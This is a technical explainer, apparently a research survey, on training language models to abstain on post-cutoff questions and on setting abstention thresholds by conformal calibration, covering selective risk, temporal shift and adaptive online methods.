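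This may be fixable, because Zheng and colleagues designed the dataset with adjustable dates. A developer could put the simulated events just before the model's real cutoff and the unknown ones just after it. The simulated events would then have to fit alongside real events from the same months, and the developer would need to stop the model from presenting the simulated ones to users as fact. A useful first test would be to train a model this way, wait a few months, and ask it about real news.

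### How learning new facts erodes abstention

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on recent information to bring it up to date. This can make the model less likely to abstain on questions it still can't answer, as happened to Llama and Olmo after training on event data alone. Shen and colleagues studied this effect in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on one of three datasets: fictional contracts, fictional authors, or real news from January to June 2025, which was after both models' cutoffs.

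The models then answered 187 questions about fictitious concepts, such as the lifespan of an imaginary creature. The table shows results for models that had already learned the real news. It gives how often people judged that a model had clearly acknowledged not knowing and had referred to the question in doing so.

| Method of fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 0% | 0% |
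| LoRA | 0% | 5.8% |
| R-Tuning | 0% | 6.8% |
| Experience replay, which mixes in examples of abstention | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 97.7% | 100% |

Every method taught the models the news almost perfectly, but after ordinary fine-tuning they never abstained. One likely reason is that every training question came with a specific answer, so the models learned to answer any question of that form. R-Tuning may have done poorly partly because it is designed to teach a model the limits of its existing knowledge, whereas the aim here was to add new facts.

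SEAT limits the change in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights, which restricts how far the model can move from its original behaviour. It also makes a copy of each training example with the subject's name replaced by a fictitious one, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model:

total loss = loss on the new facts + γ × difference from the original model on the altered examples

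The researchers set γ to 1 and measured the difference with KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. For example, a model that learns the delivery address in one contract should respond as before when asked about a contract between two companies it has never seen. When Llama learned the fictional contracts, freezing weights alone kept abstention at 80.6%, the altered examples alone kept it at 63.0%, and the two together kept it at 95.4%.

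The models still answered 99.1% of a set of basic factual questions correctly, so they hadn't simply started abstaining on everything. The method also worked on other fictional data. Models trained on contracts and tested on the fictional authors, or vice versa, abstained on 91% to 96% of questions.

Shen and colleagues report no abstention rate for real post-cutoff questions, but they give an example. They asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's). The original model said it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After ordinary fine-tuning on the fictional contracts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. After LoRA fine-tuning it named Ringo Starr, while with SEAT it still declined to answer.

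SEAT keeps a model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. When Shen and colleagues prompted the original Llama about a Chinese actor's rescue in January 2025, it responded that it could find no information and that the user's information might be wrong. This response is close to a false denial, and SEAT would do little to correct it.

### Outdated facts and reasoning training

Training a model to reason can also reduce abstention, even when the training adds no new facts. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions cover six scenarios, including false premises, missing information and "stale" knowledge, where the answer may have changed because of events after a model's pretraining. A Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention,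 and agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

The stale scenario uses FreshQA, a collection of questions about changing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed since the latest training cutoff among the tested models. More accurate models tended to abstain less often on these questions, possibly because they had learned more of the old answers.

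To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. DeepSeek R1 Distill comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on the unanswerable questions. This figure covers all the scenarios, so the effect on stale questions alone may differ.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on mathematics and science questions but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one of the datasets. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The two open models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

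The Tülu 3 family lets researchers compare the same model after each stage of post-training. Abstention generally improved as the model trained on example responses and then on preferences between responses, except on questions with missing information. Abstention then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems and compliance with checkable instructions.

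There seem to be no published AbstentionBench results for the leading models of late 2026. The newest closed models in the original test include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the 24% figure shouldn't be applied to current models. Other evidence suggests that reasoning training doesn't always prevent abstention. In *LLMLagBench*, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B answered most questions about later events, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before answering, abstained on nearly all of them.

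The tendency to answer more often may persist in some newer models. In Anthropic's factual tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Sonnet 5, so it must have declined less often. The comparison covers only two versions of one company's model, and it doesn't show whether reasoning training was responsible.

### Why guessing pays

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning models abstain less because their training rewards definite answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is.

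Reinforcement learning with this scoring can teach a model to guess. The model produces several responses to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A model that knows about earlier GPT models might guess GPT-6 Astra's context window correctly one time in five. Training favors guessing because a correct guess earns a point and an abstention never does. If every training problem has an answer, as in most collections of mathematics problems, training never includes a case where abstaining is the best response.

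Penalising wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs c points, then:

average score from guessing = p − c × (1 − p)

Guessing scores better than abstaining on average only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than c ÷ (1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a one-point penalty, and above 75% with a three-point penalty. With a one-point penalty, the guess about GPT-6 Astra would score −0.6 on average.

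A penalty works only if the model can estimate p. The model may be 95% confident in an answer that was correct at its cutoff but is now outdated, and it will give that answer even with a penalty of ten points. It needs training examples in which an answer it is confident in is wrong because the world has changed. Simulated timelines could provide these, and Zheng and colleagues already use outdated answers as rejected responses.

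### The cost of refusing known questions

Too much abstention makes a model less useful. Zheng and colleagues tested several methods that retrieve facts for Llama from a database one step at a time. The model abstained on 72.5% of the questions on average, even though the database contained the facts needed to answer them, and its accuracy was 17.1%.

Teaching a model to abstain more reliably may be worth some loss of accuracy. When the researchers raised the share of abstention examples in Llama's training from 10% to 50%, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by nearly 53%, while its accuracy on the new facts fell by 6.2%. If these are percentage points, the change would prevent about 53 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions and lose about six right answers per 100 answerable ones.

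If preventing a wrong answer is worth as much as giving a right one, this trade is worthwhile when more than about 10% of users' questions are unanswerable. If it is worth twice as much, the threshold drops to about 5.5%. The right amount of abstention training therefore depends on what people ask, and an assistant for breaking news needs more of it than one for ancient history. With a search tool, the model loses fewer right answers to caution, because a developer can use reinforcement learning to teach it to look things up where it would otherwise refuse.

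### Newness or a late year

A model could score well on tests of abstention by learning to distrust any question that contains a late year. The questions for which Zheng and colleagues reward an answer also concern 2030 to 2035, so a model can't rely on a late year alone to decide when to abstain. But it could use the year to choose which reason to give, because the boundary between "no record" and "postdates my cutoff" in their pairs always falls at the end of 2035.

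Kapoor and colleagues found evidence of a similar shortcut in learned confidence. They repeated their training after replacing the model's answers with incorrect ones but keeping the original grades. The grades no longer depended on the answers shown, so the estimator could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It still did about as well as the simple probe, though much worse than the estimator trained on the real answers. The full method therefore seems to rely partly on checking answers and partly on recognizing difficult questions.

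The estimates also worked across models. An estimator built on Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers better than one built on Llama 2 7B itself. That's useful for judging general difficulty, but training cutoffs vary by model. A question about GPT-6 Astra's context window is impossible for a model trained before Astra's release, even if later models find it easy. An estimator that relies mostly on general difficulty could miss this difference.

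The wording of invented questions provides other shortcuts. Some of the 187 questions used by Shen and colleagues describe their subject as "imaginary" or "mythical", and the fictional contracts involve companies with names like Wnzatj SAS. All the competing methods did worse when the researchers switched to fictional data without explicit cues like "imaginary". A question about a new product with an ordinary name may contain even fewer cues.

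One way to separate these possibilities is to vary the date in the question and the model's knowledge independently. For a model whose training data ends in August 2025, the test might include these questions:

| | The model has learned the answer | The model has not learned the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question contains a late date | Which city will host the 2028 Summer Olympics? | Which AI model did OpenAI put on the European market on 3 September 2026? |
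| The question contains no date | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | How many tokens can GPT-6 Astra take in at once? |

A model that relies on years would abstain on both questions in the top row and answer both in the bottom row. A model that relies on recall would abstain on both questions in the right-hand column, which is the desired behaviour. It might do so simply because training has strengthened the link between its internal signal of unfamiliarity and abstention.

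To show that it had learned to recognise new subjects, the model would also have to give the right reason for abstaining. It should say that GPT-6 Astra may be newer than its training data, but give a different reason for not knowing the name of a village schoolmaster in 1893. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report testing this. Their results show that training can preserve or increase abstention on unfamiliar subjects, but not that a model has learned to recognise which subjects are new.

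## Setting an abstention threshold by conformal calibration

Training can make a model more willing to abstain, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often the answers it still gives will be wrong. A developer who wants such a limit can leave the model unchanged, compute a confidence score for each answer, and show only the answers whose scores reach a threshold. *Conformal calibration* uses labelled examples to choose the threshold. Under one main assumption, the average error rate provably will not exceed a target set in advance.

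### Why a score needs a threshold

A confidence score can come from a trained estimator like the one Kapoor and colleagues built, from a probe on the model's activations, or from the probability the model assigns to its own words. These scores only rank answers from more to less trustworthy. A developer can't use the score alone to decide when the model should abstain, because a score of 0.8 may mean 80% accuracy for one model and 60% for another.

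Some confidence scores rank answers fairly well but have no usable threshold for abstaining. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, tested two measures of a model's own confidence on competition mathematics problems. Both ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but neither had a threshold that passed a statistical test for keeping selective risk, the share of wrong answers among those given, below any of the targets, which ranged from 0.5% to 2%. When the system instead scored answers by solving each problem again several times and comparing the results, it could give 76.1% of its answers and keep selective risk below 1.5% in all 15 test splits. This may not work as well for post-cutoff questions, since a model can't work out who won last week's election by trying the question again.

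The conformal guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but the model then has to abstain much more often to meet it.

### Exchangeability

The main assumption is *exchangeability*. Suppose a teacher shuffles 1,000 exam papers and marks 999 of them, of which 99 fail. The last paper is no more likely to fail than any other, so the marked papers are a good guide to it. If the teacher had marked the papers in the order students handed them in, the last one might come from someone who struggled until the final minute, and the other 999 would be a worse guide.

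A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. This is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they aren't independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. For an abstention threshold, the condition means that a user's next question could not be picked out statistically if it were shuffled in among the labelled ones. Questions about new events make this assumption less plausible.

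### The calibration rule

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a model, a confidence score and a target for the joint error rate, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.
2. Collect *n* calibration questions with verified answers. They should come from the same source as the questions users will ask.
3. Have the model answer every calibration question, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
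4. Start with a threshold so high that the model abstains on everything. Lower it as far as possible while keeping the corrected error rate at or below the target:

(number answered wrongly + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

5. Answer a new question only if its score reaches the threshold.

Suppose there are 999 calibration questions and the target is 10%. The model may answer at most 99 of them wrongly, because (99 + 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10. Lowering the threshold makes the model answer more questions and make more mistakes. If the 99th wrong answer has a score of 0.64 and the 100th has a score of 0.61, the threshold is set just above 0.61. The model will then answer a new question that scores 0.70 and abstain on one that scores 0.55.

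The rule is a special case of the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof of it. Someone who knew the right answers to all 1,000 questions, including the new one, could pick the lowest threshold at which the model gets at most 100 wrong. This threshold is the same whichever question is the new one. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the model answers it wrongly at this threshold is at most 100 in 1,000. The real threshold allows only 99 wrong answers among the other 999, so it can't be lower than this one. Raising the threshold never adds a wrong answer, so the real threshold also keeps the chance of an error to at most 10%.

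The added 1 matters most when the calibration set is small. With a 5% target, the method can't allow any answers until it has 19 calibration questions, because even with no errors the corrected rate is 1 ÷ (n + 1).

As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the guarantee is an average over both the calibration set and the new question. A developer who draws an easy calibration set will get a threshold that is too low. In the example with 999 questions, if no two scores are equal, about one calibration set in seven would give a threshold with a true error rate above 11%. Stricter versions of the method limit the chance of setting the threshold too low, usually to 5%, so they abstain more often.

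### Agreement among sampled answers

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). They based their score mainly on the idea that a model should keep giving an answer it has learned. They had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once in its most probable wording, then ten more times with some randomness.

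The researchers compared three scores. For the first, Gemini rated how similar the first answer was to each of the ten others, and the *match count* was the number that matched. For the *expected match count*, Gemini estimated the number of matches in a single step, and the researchers averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probability Gemini gave each. This score can take any value between 0 and 10, so it allows finer thresholds. The third score was the log-probability of the first answer, which tends to fall as an answer gets longer.

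The researchers tested the scores on two datasets, but neither measures whether a model recognises something new. TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions from 2017. Temporal Sequences, despite its name, is a set of reasoning puzzles that contain all the information needed to answer them. A typical one lists where people saw Jennifer during the day and asks when she could have gone to the library.

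The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 puzzles and 800 trivia questions. Each cell gives the share of all test questions that the model answered wrongly, then the share on which it abstained.

| Dataset and target | Match count | Expected match count | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | 1.5% / 40.5% | 3.5% / 33.1% | 3.8% / 61.4% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | 6.5% / 11.2% | 8.2% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 21.9% |
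| TriviaQA, 10% | 0% / 100% | 7.1% / 65.3% | 6.2% / 54.4% |

The error rate stayed below the target in every case. On the puzzles, where answers are often long, both agreement scores needed far fewer abstentions than log-probability. On trivia, log-probability did slightly better.

On TriviaQA, the match count met the 10% target only by abstaining on every question. The published averages imply that if the system had answered only when all ten samples matched the first answer, it would still have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Gemini apparently gave the same wrong answer in every sample for those questions, and no threshold on agreement can separate such errors from correct answers that are equally consistent.

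As the formula predicts, the method abstained on every question when the target was 5% and the calibration set had only 10 or 15 questions. A version without the added 1 did answer, but its error rate was 7.9% with 10 calibration puzzles and the expected match count.

The guarantee also covers only what the grading program marks as wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked each grader by hand on 100 examples and concluded that the true error rate could exceed the measured rate by up to about five percentage points for the puzzles and one point for trivia.

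### Limiting selective risk

The calibration rule limits the joint error rate, which a system can keep low by answering few questions. In the 999-question example, 99 wrong answers would be 11% of 900 answers but 66% of 150, and the rule permits both. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, is more useful because users can see whether the model answered and want to know if they can trust the answer. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, see a use for limiting joint error when an organisation must keep total harm under a fixed limit, and for limiting selective risk when it wants to act only on low-risk cases.

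Joint error, the share of all questions answered wrongly, can fall while the error rate among answered questions rises. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tightened the TriviaQA target from 20% to 10%, using the expected match count, joint error fell from 14.2% to 7.1%. But abstentions rose from 11.5% to 65.3%, so the share of wrong answers among those given rose from about 16% to about 20%.

This is also why the simple rule doesn't work for selective risk. The rule's proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the error rate. Raising the threshold can't add wrong answers, but it can remove right ones. If a model gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a higher threshold removes five of the right ones, selective risk doubles from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos notes that the rule can fail arbitrarily badly for measures like this.

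The failure can be small. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an example with 25 calibration questions and a 20% target. A method that several of them had published earlier that year gave a selective risk of 20.8%, which is enough to disprove the general guarantee.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses confidence intervals instead. For each possible confidence threshold, the method counts the answers and the errors among them, then calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. It picks the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the target error rate. For a single threshold and 95% confidence, a 5% target requires at least 59 answers, even if none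 are wrong, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would get 59 answers in a row right slightly less than 5% of the time.

The experiments covered seven open models on TriviaQA, with 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. The score was semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. The table shows results for four of the models, using the tighter of two kinds of confidence interval.

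| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered, 5% target | Wrong among answers, 5% target | Splits with no valid threshold, 5% target | Answered, 10% target | Wrong among answers, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 | 51.7% | 8.6% |
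| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 | 56.7% | 8.6% |

Average selective risk stayed below the 10% target for all four models. The 5% target was much harder for the weaker ones. Vicuna had a valid threshold in only one of 100 splits, and its selective risk on the test questions in that split was 5.7%. Trying many thresholds will occasionally turn up one that looks safe only by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof corrects for this by using a fixed list of thresholds and a stricter confidence level for each. In their experiments, they scanned every calibration score without that correction, so the results show how the method performs in practice but don't directly test the guarantee.

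Wang and colleagues got much lower answer rates on the same dataset. Their method uses one set of labelled questions to find a safe threshold, then a second set to lower it by a limited amount. With a target risk of 20%, four Qwen models answered between 0.4% and 39% of TriviaQA questions, with a selective risk of about 9% to 12%. The earlier method, which lacks a valid proof, answered 35% to 64% with a selective risk close to 20%. Having a valid proof therefore meant answering far fewer questions on TriviaQA, although the new method answered 61% to 78% of questions on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

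The two papers' results also differ on how hard TriviaQA is. Qwen2.5 7B had an error rate of only 12.5% in Dong and Shinnou's test when it answered every question, but in the other study the earlier method had to withhold about two thirds of the same model's answers to keep selective risk near 20%. Grading is a likely reason. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so a wrong name in an otherwise similar sentence might pass. A certified error rate of 5% can therefore mean different things under different graders.

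### Average and per-group guarantees

Joint error and selective risk are both averages over all kinds of questions, so good results on common questions can hide terrible results on rare ones. In a hypothetical test, 5% of the questions are post-cutoff. The model confidently answers all of these from memory, and nearly all of its answers are out of date.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Total |
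|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions | 808 | 42 | 100 | 950 |
| Post-cutoff questions | 2 | 48 | 0 | 50 |
| All questions | 810 | 90 | 100 | 1,000 |

The joint error rate is 9%, and selective risk is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The system meets a 10% limit on either measure while getting 96% of post-cutoff questions wrong.

This is most likely with familiar entities whose facts have changed. If a model invents a context window for GPT-6 Astra, it will probably give different numbers in different samples, so its agreement score will be low. But if it is asked for the current champion and its training data ends with last year's, it may name the same person all ten times. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't detect errors a model makes with complete confidence.

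One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group of questions. With 50 labelled post-cutoff questions and a 10% target, the model could answer at most four of them wrongly, because (4 + 1) ÷ 51 is 9.8%. The model in the table would have to abstain on almost all of them.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this approach with groups based on features such as subject and difficulty. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials when they changed the mix of groups in the test questions. Their method sets thresholds for both broad and narrow groups and tries the narrowest group first. It also requires stronger evidence for each threshold because it tests several at once.

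On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Without grouping by difficulty, results exceeded the limit in about 11% of trials. The method did less well on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, where Qwen abstained on every question and Llama slightly exceeded the limit for at least one group.

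Salem and colleagues didn't test a group of post-cutoff questions. Such a group would add a further problem, because the system has to know which group a question belongs to before it can apply the right threshold. If a post-cutoff question contains no date, the system has to recognise that the subject is new, which is what the threshold was supposed to help it do.

A developer could instead group questions by whether the system flags them as new. The guarantee would then apply separately to flagged and unflagged questions, and the unflagged group would include any post-cutoff questions the system missed. In the earlier example with 10 post-cutoff questions out of 100, the system flags 26 questions and leaves 74 unflagged, two of them post-cutoff. Wrong answers to both would add less than three percentage points to the unflagged group's joint error rate.

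## What happens to the guarantee when questions become newer

A conformal threshold keeps its guarantee only while users' questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. A question about GPT-6 Astra breaks this assumption if the developer collected the calibration set before anyone had heard of the model. Developers often calibrate on much older questions, such as those in TriviaQA.

*Temporal shift* is a change over time in which questions people ask or which answers are correct. A developer can sometimes tell from the wording of questions that people have started asking about new entities, but the wording doesn't show when a fact about a familiar entity has changed. For example, the calibration set might include "Which Claude model does Anthropic advise developers to start with?", and a user might ask the same question a year later, after the advice has changed. The model would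 give the same answer with the same confidence score, but the answer would now be wrong.

### An illustrative mix of old and new questions

In a hypothetical example, a developer calibrates a threshold on 999 older questions with a 10% target for joint error. The model answers 80% of them and gets 99 wrong, for a joint error rate of 9.9%. Users then start asking post-cutoff questions too. The model is less confident about these, so it answers only 40% of them, but 90% of those answers are wrong. Its joint error rate on new questions is therefore 36%.

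| Share of questions that are new | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| 25% | 16.4% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 23.0% | 38.3% |

The confidence score helps here because it halves the share of questions that the model answers. But the threshold left almost no margin, so one new question in 200 is enough to push the joint error rate above 10%. The share of new questions also tends to grow while the model is in service, so a threshold adequate at release can fail later without any change to the system.

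The 90% figure is plausible for a small model, since Llama 3.1 8B did about as badly on EvoWiki's uncharted facts.

### The minimum abstention

Raising the threshold can bring the error rate down again, but there is a limit to how cheaply it can do so. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the smallest share of questions on which a model must abstain to meet a target for selective risk:

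minimum abstention = (m − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Here *m* is the error rate when the model answers everything, and *a* is the target, which is lower than *m*.

The formula follows from counting the wrong answers. If the model abstains on a share *b* of the questions, it answers 1 − *b* of them, and it gets at most *a* × (1 − *b*) of all questions wrong. The other wrong answers must be among those it withholds, so they account for at most *b* of all questions. So *m* ≤ *a* × (1 − *b*) + *b*, and solving for *b* gives the formula.

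Suppose the target is a 10% error rate among answered questions, and a model that answers everything gets 20% of older questions and 90% of new ones wrong. If all the questions are older, the model must abstain on at least 11% of them. If a quarter are new, its error rate when answering everything rises to 37.5% and the minimum abstention rate to 31%. If all are new, the minimum is 89%. For a joint error target, which limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, the minimum is the error rate when answering everything minus the target, or 27.5% when a quarter are new.

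A model reaches the minimum abstention rate only if its confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every right one, and real scores rank answers much less accurately. Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and found that the best general-purpose score was agreement among sampled answers. For Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA, the minimum abstention rate at a 10% error target was 27%, but even the best result required abstaining on 99% of the questions. Relaxing the target to 15% reduced abstention to 35%.

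Before calibrating, developers can use the formula to check whether the target is realistic by labeling a sample of recent questions and measuring *m*. Larger models have a lower *m* on older facts. On TriviaQA, the minimum fell from 50% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5 to 19% for the 72B version. But a larger model with the same cutoff still has no data on later events, so extra size should help much less with new questions.

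### No test across a real cutoff

No published study seems to have calibrated an abstention threshold on questions from before a model's real cutoff and tested it on questions from after. The evidence comes from other kinds of shift, such as applying a threshold calibrated on one collection of questions to another.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because the questions in *LLMLagBench* are already dated. Researchers could calibrate a threshold on questions from before a model's cutoff and then measure the error rate for each later month. The results would probably vary a lot between models. GPT-4o already abstains on nearly all questions about later events, so a threshold would have few wrong answers to remove. For GPT-OSS-120B, which answers most of these questions, the result would depend on how confident the model is in the answers it makes up.

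The closest available comparison may be the shift between common and obscure knowledge. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) set thresholds for 12 models on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known entities. The models answered too often. Thresholds set on PopQA were too cautious on TriviaQA. The confidence score was the probability each model gave to its own answer being true. The transfer didn't affect how this score ranked the answers, so the problem was where the threshold was set.

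In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort customer messages by topic. They certified thresholds for a selective risk of 10%, then changed the subject matter, the frequency of each correct option or the options themselves. In one of the ten test settings, half of the requests fitted none of the listed topics. The models exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when the confidence score was trained on several signals, and in 5 to 15 when the score was the probability of the top option. The researchers note that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has never encountered.

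The confidence score leaves out one obvious signal, which is how far an input lies from familiar examples. This is because some unusual inputs were easy, and the model gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that looked familiar. Questions about familiar entities whose facts have changed are likely to get confident wrong answers too. The system did use distance to set a stricter threshold for unusual inputs, but this made little difference.

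### Training a calibrator on shifted questions

An early remedy was to include some questions from outside the usual source when training the confidence score. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model from Google, to find answers in Wikipedia passages. They tested it on equal mixtures of Wikipedia questions and questions from another source, such as news articles or trivia websites.

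When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time for the usual questions and 45% for the newer ones. Any single probability threshold was therefore too strict for the usual questions and too lax for the newer ones.

The researchers trained a separate program, a *calibrator*, to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 usual questions and 1,600 from a third source that didn't appear in the test, and averaged the results over 20 combinations of sources.

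| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on usual questions only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on usual and shifted questions | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the answers | 74.9% |

Most of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, and the shifted questions added 2.4 percentage points. They helped more when the known source resembled the unknown one. For example, trivia questions helped with questions from a search engine dataset because both came with snippets from the web.

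A developer could apply this to post-cutoff questions by training a calibrator on last month's news and using it on next month's. The two months' news would have a lot in common, so the gain might be larger than 2.4 points. But in these experiments almost every question came with a passage containing the answer, so the model's failures were rarely due to missing information. The method also improves how answers are ranked but doesn't guarantee any error rate.

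### Reweighting the calibration questions

Reweighting keeps the old calibration set but counts some of its questions more than others:

weight = share among users' questions ÷ share among calibration questions

If medical questions make up 5% of the calibration set and 10% of what users ask, each medical question counts twice. The developer then sets the threshold using the weighted error rate.

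According to Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, reweighting the calibration questions is valid if the developer knows the weights or can estimate them very accurately, and if the relation between questions and correct answers stays the same. New facts violate both conditions. The calibration set contains no questions about a product released last week, so there are none to count more heavily, and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. If a champion has lost the title, the question of who holds it has a different answer, and reweighting the old question can't correct its label.

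*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the zero by comparing the meaning of questions. It gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and it worked better than the standard method when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This weighting could do harm when the new questions are about new entities. The calibration questions most like one about GPT-6 Astra would be about earlier GPT models. If the model answers those well, giving them more weight would lower the threshold when it should rise.

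Reweighting also can't get around the minimum abstention, which applies however the developer chooses the threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold after each question

A system that learns whether its answers were right can keep adjusting. *Adaptive conformal inference*, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, was designed for predictions that take the form of a set of possible answers. The system aims for the right answer to be in the set, say, 90% of the time. After each prediction, it updates the error rate it uses to build the next set:

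next setting = current setting + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the size of each step. A miss lowers the setting, which makes the next set larger and so more likely to contain the right answer.

For abstention, the equivalent rule moves the confidence threshold:

next threshold = current threshold + γ × (error − target)

Here the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.005, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0045 and every other question lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold therefore stays level on average when the model answers one question in ten wrongly.

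The original method guarantees, without any assumption about the data, that the average error rate approaches the target over a long enough period, even if someone chooses the questions to make the method fail. This holds because the setting can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, so deviations above and below the target must nearly cancel out. With the same target and step size, and a starting value of 10%, the average is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 1.8 points after 10,000.

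Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices by predicting a range for each day's volatility. A fixed setting failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

The best step size depends on how fast the world is changing, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run the method with several step sizes at once and favour those that have done best recently. They also discuss a criticism of the original method, that it may reach the right average by swinging between too strict and too lax without ever finding a good setting, and present evidence that the new method doesn't do this.

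The abstention rule limits average joint error but not selective risk, and the system can offset many wrong answers about new events by answering old questions very cautiously. Raising the threshold also removes many correct but less certain answers before it removes a confident, outdated one.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Most products never receive the correct answer to each question. At best, a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for this situation called ExAUL, which targets selective risk and needs feedback only on the answers that users see.

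ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favouring those with larger weights. A right answer gets no penalty, a wrong one gets a penalty of about 1, and an abstention gets a penalty about equal to the target. If the target is 0.1, answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being wrong is below about 10%. ExAUL then lowers the weights of thresholds that lead to high penalties.

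Evaluating 1,000 thresholds one at a time would be slow, but each result applies to many of them. Suppose the model shows an answer with a confidence score of 0.7 and the user marks it wrong. The model would have shown the same answer at every threshold up to 0.7, so the method can update them all at once. If the model abstains, it would also have abstained at every threshold above the score, so the method can update those together.

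Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, selective risk exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T as the number of questions, T, grows. The bound becomes loose if the system abstains on nearly every question.

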